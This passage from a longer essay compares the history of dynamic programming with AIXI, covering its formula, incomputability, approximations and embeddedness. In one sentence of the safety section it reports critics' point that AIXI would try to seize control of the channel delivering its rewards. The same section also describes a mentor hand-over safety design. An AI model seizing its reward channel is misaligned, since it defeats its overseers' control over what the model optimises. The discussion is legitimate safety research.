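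The history of dynamic programming might encourage people who work on AIXI if the method began as idealized theory and became useful decades later, but it may have little to offer them if the method was practical all along. Nobody seems to have published either argument, so the comparison is a reconstruction of what someone could argue. Hutter (2016), in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, sums up his theory as "Solomonoff + Bellman = Universal Artificial Intelligence", which makes Bellman's equations an ingredient of AIXI rather than a precedent for it.

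### AIXI's formula

At each step the agent takes an action a and then perceives something, e, which includes a reward r. Its history h is the complete record of actions and perceptions so far. Let V(h) be the highest total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life. Then

V(h) = the largest value, over all actions a, of the sum over all e of ξ(e | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, e)],

where ξ(e | h, a) is the probability the agent gives to perceiving e after action a. AIXI takes the action that achieves the largest value. This is Bellman's equation with a history in place of the state.

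The probabilities come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964:

ξ(e | h, a) = the sum over all environments ν of w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a).

Each environment ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start with more weight. After each perception, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it best.

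Suppose an agent has two buttons and considers only two environments. In both, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button gives no reward in the first environment, which has a 3-bit program, and a reward of 3 in the second, which has a 5-bit program. The environments have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent.

| Presses left | Expected reward, left first | Expected reward, right first | Choice |
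|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Left |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Either |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Right |

With three presses left, the agent tries the right button to find out which environment it is in. Like the workshop manager with an untried machine, it counts what it might learn as part of an action's value.

AIXI keeps Bellman's equation but loses most of what made it useful to planners. Dynamic programming saves work because many sequences of decisions lead to the same state. AIXI values histories instead, and two different histories stay distinct even if they leave the agent in the same situation. With two actions and two possible perceptions at each step, there are about a trillion histories after 20 steps, and AIXI would have to value each one.

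### Why no program can run it

AIXI is incomputable because it considers every environment a program could compute. Some of those programs run forever without producing the next perception. Turing's result implies that no program can identify all of them, so no program can calculate the exact probabilities. Having a trillion histories to consider would only make AIXI intractable.

A computer can still estimate the probabilities by running more and more programs for longer and longer. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked whether this would eventually lead to AIXI's choices. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually get as close as desired to the right one, even though nobody can tell when that has happened. They argued that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit computable, because otherwise it would be "useless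 to guide practical research".

They showed that AIXI fails the standard for two reasons. First, two actions can have equal value. With two presses left in the example, a program that kept refining its estimate of the 20 per cent might get 19.9, then 20.1, then 19.99, and switch between the buttons forever. Second, for an agent with an endless future, Hutter's original definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which makes the value even harder to approximate.

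Leike and Hutter fixed both problems. Their agent accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and they define value one step at a time, as Bellman did, instead of over the whole future at once. This version is limit computable but still incomputable, because there is no way to tell when the program's answer is good enough. In Bellman's endless investment process, the investor can calculate beforehand how many rounds will bring the error below a cent.

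Their results also show that the incomputability of "Solomonoff + Bellman" comes from Solomonoff's half, which does the learning. If the agent already knows its environment, and a program can simulate that environment, then an ordinary program can find an action within any chosen margin of the best. Bellman's half can therefore be run, though it is often too slow to be practical.

### Approximations on small tasks

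In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others built an agent that replaces both halves of AIXI with methods that need less computation. It predicts the next bit from the last few using a mixture of simple models instead of all programs, and it samples some futures at random instead of searching every one. The forum comment *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* gives the best-known result in its title.

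In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested agents of this family in mazes. In a 10 × 10 maze, the agent could see only which of the four neighbouring squares were walls. It lost 1 point for walking over an empty square and 10 for bumping into a wall. One square, which looked like any other, gave 100 points three times out of four. The best policy is to find that square and stay there, which earns an average of 75 points a step.

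Even here the agent could not consider every possible maze. A 6 × 6 maze made only of walls and empty squares has 2³⁶ possible forms, about 69 billion, too many to hold in memory. One version of the agent therefore knew the layout and was uncertain only about where the reward was. Another treated each square as a separate unknown. The second version did significantly better because it had more to learn and explored more of the maze, but both had almost stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a 20 × 20 maze, the second version settled on a poor reward square without finding a better one. In the main experiments the agents planned only six steps ahead, because longer searches took too much computing time. Aslanides and colleagues describe these agents as models of rational behaviour that they did not intend to be efficient or practical.

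Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the planning. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward each action will bring over the next several steps if it keeps behaving as it does now, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. This resembles a round of Howard's policy iteration. In its ideal form, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward if its predictor can represent the consequences of its own behaviour.

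They also compared a computable version of AIQI with the 2011 agent on three tasks: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit, a poker game with three cards, and a grid of 16 squares. AIQI did better on all three given the same computing time. The 2011 agent can play these games perfectly, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation. Because all three tasks come from the 2011 experiments, the comparison shows that AIQI needs less computation but doesn't show that it can solve harder problems.

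Bellman and Dreyfus's steel problem was also small, with invented figures. But their computer solved the actual equation for that problem, whereas the maze agents are simpler than AIXI and may make mistakes that AIXI would not.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, worked out how wrong an agent's predictions can be if it uses an approximation of AIXI's predictor. The approximation may be accurate on average in training and still have an error in a particular environment that grows in proportion to

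κ × η × 2^K.

Here η is the average error in training, K is the length in bits of the environment's program, and κ measures how much more often the agent reaches some situation than the training data did. The factor 2^K appears because training seldom includes complex environments, so even large errors in them hardly affect the average. For a 20-bit environment, this factor is about a million. Suwandi proved that the error is this large, up to a constant, in infinitely many computable environments, and that computable predictors can also have errors this large.

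Planning amplifies the model's errors, because a planner prefers actions whose results the model overestimates. The errors are also hard to detect, because nobody can compare an approximation of AIXI with AIXI itself, whereas Bellman and Dreyfus could check their polynomial against an ordinary grid.

### The argument against the comparison

A critic could put the case as follows.

1. A precedent supports a theory only if it shared that theory's main handicap.
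2. Dynamic programming was practical from the start.
3. Nobody can run AIXI.
4. So the success of dynamic programming is little reason to expect success from AIXI.

Dynamic programming yielded computed curves about a year after Bellman made it public, so citing it doesn't answer the doubt that a theory nobody can run, such as AIXI, will ever be useful.

But the precedent of dynamic programming can answer one doubt about AIXI without answering the others. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks an exact equation is worthless once a problem is too large to solve. Schneider National could never have filled in Bellman's table for its drivers, yet its modellers built a useful system on the idea of a value function.

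Schneider's problem, unlike AIXI, has small versions that can be solved exactly, which matters when an approximation has to be checked. A modeller can solve a fleet of three trucks exactly and see how close the estimates come. Even an AIXI agent that lives for one step needs probabilities that depend on every program. Cutting the list down to two environments, as with the buttons, makes the sums easy but leaves out the part in dispute. A defender of AIXI could reply that a table as large as Schneider's will never exist either, so it might as well be incomputable. That is nearly true for someone who only wants a usable approximation.

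### Shannon's chess program

Chess is the usual example in defence of unbounded solutions, which fully specify how to solve a problem given unlimited computing power. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another.

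Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal continuation to the end of the game. Shannon then turned to programs that could run in practice, which look some moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by factors such as the balance of pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, with the help of several new ideas, including a way to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

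Defenders of unbounded solutions conclude that anyone who couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what solving it involves. This seems true of Poe, who lacked the idea of search as well as a fast machine. People could see from Shannon's perfect chess program that Poe was wrong without having to run it.

As a precedent for AIXI, though, chess has the same weakness as dynamic programming. If a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, every game must end, and perfect play is a finite search. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 10¹¹⁸ possible games of 40 moves a side, so the search is intractable, but unlike AIXI it is computable. Shannon's perfect program is in effect Bellman's backward recursion with an opponent who picks the lowest value at every other step. Programmers could also measure their progress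 towards it by playing games.

Leike and Hutter contrast chess with predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting. Nobody can give a program complete rules for these tasks, so it has no game tree to search. AIXI is a proposal for what to do when the rules are unknown, which is probably the best argument for it as an unbounded solution. It may do for learning what Shannon's outline did for chess. But chess programs didn't have to learn the rules, and learning them is what makes AIXI incomputable.

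A closer precedent would be an incomputable ideal that led to a method people use. One candidate is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. The principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. The length of the shortest program that outputs the data is incomputable, but a statistician can instead calculate the length of a description in a chosen code.

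### Practical by which test?

"Practical from the start" could refer to any of the five tests, and the two theories differ more on some than on others.

| Test | Dynamic programming by about 1960 | AIXI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mostly problems of planning | The question of what an ideal general agent would do |
| Aim | Theorems and answers | A general theory |
| Executability | Yes, exactly or to a chosen accuracy in the standard cases | No |
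| Computation | Yes, mostly with one or two state variables | Only for simplified relatives |
| Use | Little evidence | As a reference point for researchers |

The critic is right if he means that a machine could carry out Bellman's procedures, but the evidence is against the claim that organisations used his results from the start.

Practical origins by themselves do little to weaken the comparison with AIXI. The comparison fails because a planner could apply the gold-mining equation's rule, while AIXI is incomputable. That would still be true if a mathematician had invented the equation as a puzzle and the Air Force had commissioned AIXI. A practical origin does make executability more likely, because a theorist with a client has a good reason to produce something that can be carried out.

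Some of Bellman's work was less practical than the rest. His endless processes were harmless idealizations. The theory of learning that he and Kalaba published in 1959 comes closest to AIXI, since it makes knowledge part of the state, and they reported no numerical results for it. The exact theory requires the state to include everything the learner knows. Reinforcement learning eventually succeeded with unknown probabilities, but mostly with methods that don't meet this requirement, so the 1959 theory is only a partly encouraging precedent for AIXI.

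### Guidance from a theory nobody can run

Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo researcher who has written with Hutter, finds Markov decision processes much less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, but thinks they have probably been far more useful. They are useful because their restrictive assumptions permit fast algorithms. In many video games, for example, the next situation depends only on the present one and the player's action, exactly as the model requires. Some of these algorithms work tolerably well even where that assumption is slightly false, as in robotics.

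Wyeth still backs AIXI, and his series of posts, *AIXI Agent foundations*, starts from the thesis that AIXI theory should be a central paradigm for agent foundations. He doesn't expect Markov assumptions to lead to general intelligence, and thinks a generally intelligent system would use Markov models only where it had found for itself that they help. He adds that the balance of usefulness may already be shifting as AI becomes more general.

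Wyeth judges theories of intelligence by three standards. Their conclusions should not depend on arbitrary details of the definitions. It should be clear how an agent could learn whatever the theory leaves open. And there should be a smooth version of the problem, because engineers train neural networks by making many small adjustments. In Wyeth's view, Solomonoff's theory of prediction does well on all three. The choice of programming language soon stops mattering as data accumulate, and training a language model to predict text is a smooth version of Solomonoff's problem. AIXI does less well. Aslanides and colleagues report that a bad choice of starting weights can make it perform poorly even in the long run. Wyeth admits that hope may have influenced his judgement, because he worries that if he is wrong, there is no way to make AI safe in time.

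The evidence that AIXI has guided successful designs is weak. Veness and colleagues did derive their 2011 agent from the formula, but it plays simple games. Wyeth also regards MuZero, a much stronger game-playing program from DeepMind, as obviously inspired by AIXI. David Silver worked on both programs, which makes some influence plausible but does not show that MuZero's design came from AIXI. Engineers did not need AIXI to build language models, and theorists noticed the models' resemblance to Solomonoff's predictor afterwards. Suwandi cites several papers that explore this resemblance, but cautions that they do not establish that any deployed model is accurate enough for the guarantees to apply.

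An exact optimum can also serve as a standard for judging performance. The Carnegie team, for example, could compare a paint factory's record with their rule. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence, defined as expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. But nobody can calculate how far a real system falls short of AIXI, because neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

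The case that AIXI guided research is stronger for safety, where a theory can be useful without being run. Because AIXI is defined exactly, researchers can argue about what such an agent would do. Critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards, and nobody could reply that the definition meant something else. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a programme of research on making AI safe, takes AIXI as its starting point but calls it a simplistic model of ideal agency.

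Researchers have also recently studied which safety guarantees would survive approximation. In 2026 Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed Golden Handcuffs, a pessimistic relative of AIXI that hands control to a mentor when it expects too little reward. They proved guarantees for the ideal agent and left computable versions for later. Suwandi then showed that a small error in the predicted reward can change when the agent hands over, and that a more cautious threshold ensures it still hands over whenever the ideal agent would. Suppose the ideal agent hands over when it expects less than 0.60, and the approximation is never off by more than 0.05. An agent that hands over below 0.65 will sometimes do so needlessly, but never too late. This result can guide the design of a real agent even though nobody can run the ideal one, as long as someone can establish the 0.05 bound.

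### An agent outside its world

AIXI may have a bigger limitation than incomputability. In the formula, the agent sends actions to an environment and receives perceptions from it, but is not part of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to playing a video game, where the player watches a screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, and runs on hardware that it or someone else could alter.

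Bellman's dynamic programming, like AIXI, assumes that the decision maker is outside the system. This assumption is harmless for the operator of a faulty machine, because no fault in the machine will change his policy. Dynamic programming succeeded on problems where this limitation did not matter, so we cannot infer from its success whether AIXI can overcome the limitation.

An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI, and analyzed it in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions of the reward never become reliable. However, in their proof an adversary picks the actions, and the agent itself might never choose such a sequence. They also proved that a standard correction,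 which makes the probabilities add up to 1, lets the agent learn any environment that does not involve chance.

They prefer another version, reflective AIXI, whose environments can contain agents as powerful as itself. Like Leike and Hutter's version, it has a procedure that improves its answer for as long as it runs. But it assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves its own program.

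*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of the same agent play a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to betray. The agents in the paper cooperate, because each expects its copy to choose as it does. The paper presents them as a theoretical model of current AI agents, which run on models that also predict both actions and observations. If the model fits, researchers could test parts of the theory on existing systems. But those systems came before this version of the theory, so this would not be a case in which theory preceded practice.

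### Theory without experiments

The same questions came up in August 2025 in the comments on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations*. Altair had written that he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. He thought he already had enough information about agents and only needed to understand it.

An anonymous commenter objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. The commenter added that humans and current AI models are available for study, and that a theory of agents that explains nothing about either is unlikely to fit the first powerful systems. A commenter called aysja replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes, such as Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines, account for a large share of scientific progress. The first commenter answered that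 scientists had corrected or discarded such theories by checking them against observations.

The point about selection also applies to dynamic programming, which is an appealing precedent because it succeeded. A fair assessment would also include ideas that began alongside it but achieved little, such as RAND's broad systems analysis and Bellman's hope for a general rule based on ratios of gain to loss.

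Altair conceded that he had not ruled out applying his theory, and said he would look for ways to do so once it made strong claims. It had not reached that point after more than three years of work, and he thought it might need a few more. He also conceded that he was unsure about Turing, his leading example. Two commenters doubted that Turing had been trying to build better computers, and one of them pointed out that his 1936 theory answered a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert.

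If they are right, Turing is a better precedent for theory developed without a client than Altair had supposed, but he is still an awkward precedent for AIXI. Engineers can build the universal machine in Turing's paper, except for its unlimited memory, and they can learn from the paper's incomputable problems what not to attempt.

Wyeth offered the only experimental evidence in the discussion. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without special training, at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, and they apparently were. He also mentioned Peter Bloem's finding that training a model on similar artificial sequences first made it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth called the connection very loose. Still, his prediction could have failed, which makes it the kind of test the anonymous commenter had asked for. But it concerns only Solomonoff's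 half of AIXI, which doesn't include decision-making.

### Clients and computers as discipline

The history of dynamic programming may hold a different lesson, that theory succeeds when it has to meet clients' needs and work within the limits of computers. This has a fair amount of support, since the demands of the Carnegie team's sponsors and the small memories of RAND's computers both pushed theorists towards methods that people could carry out. Wyeth draws a similar lesson for his own field, agent foundations. He thinks most researchers there should plan how each project will lead to something that runs, and that the decision theory of five years ago should by now be turning into machine learning papers.

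But having a client did not guarantee that a result would be used. The gold-mining rule and the inventory formulas both grew out of military problems, yet neither has a documented user from the 1950s. Economists and AI researchers adopted the general theory, although nobody at RAND had asked for a theory of household saving or of game-playing programs. The discipline of working for a client may have mattered less for choosing the subject than for keeping the theory in a form that others could later compute with.

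Calculation also exposes mistakes, such as the wrong denominators in Bellman's gold-mining rule. AIXI researchers have to find their mistakes by reading proofs. In 2025, for example, Wyeth pointed out that a published proof about Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions instead of planning far ahead, relied on unjustified assumptions. A year later, Kim and Lee avoided those assumptions by having the agent occasionally act at random. Reading a proof can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its assumptions, but a client with a warehouse can also notice that the assumptions don't describe the warehouse.
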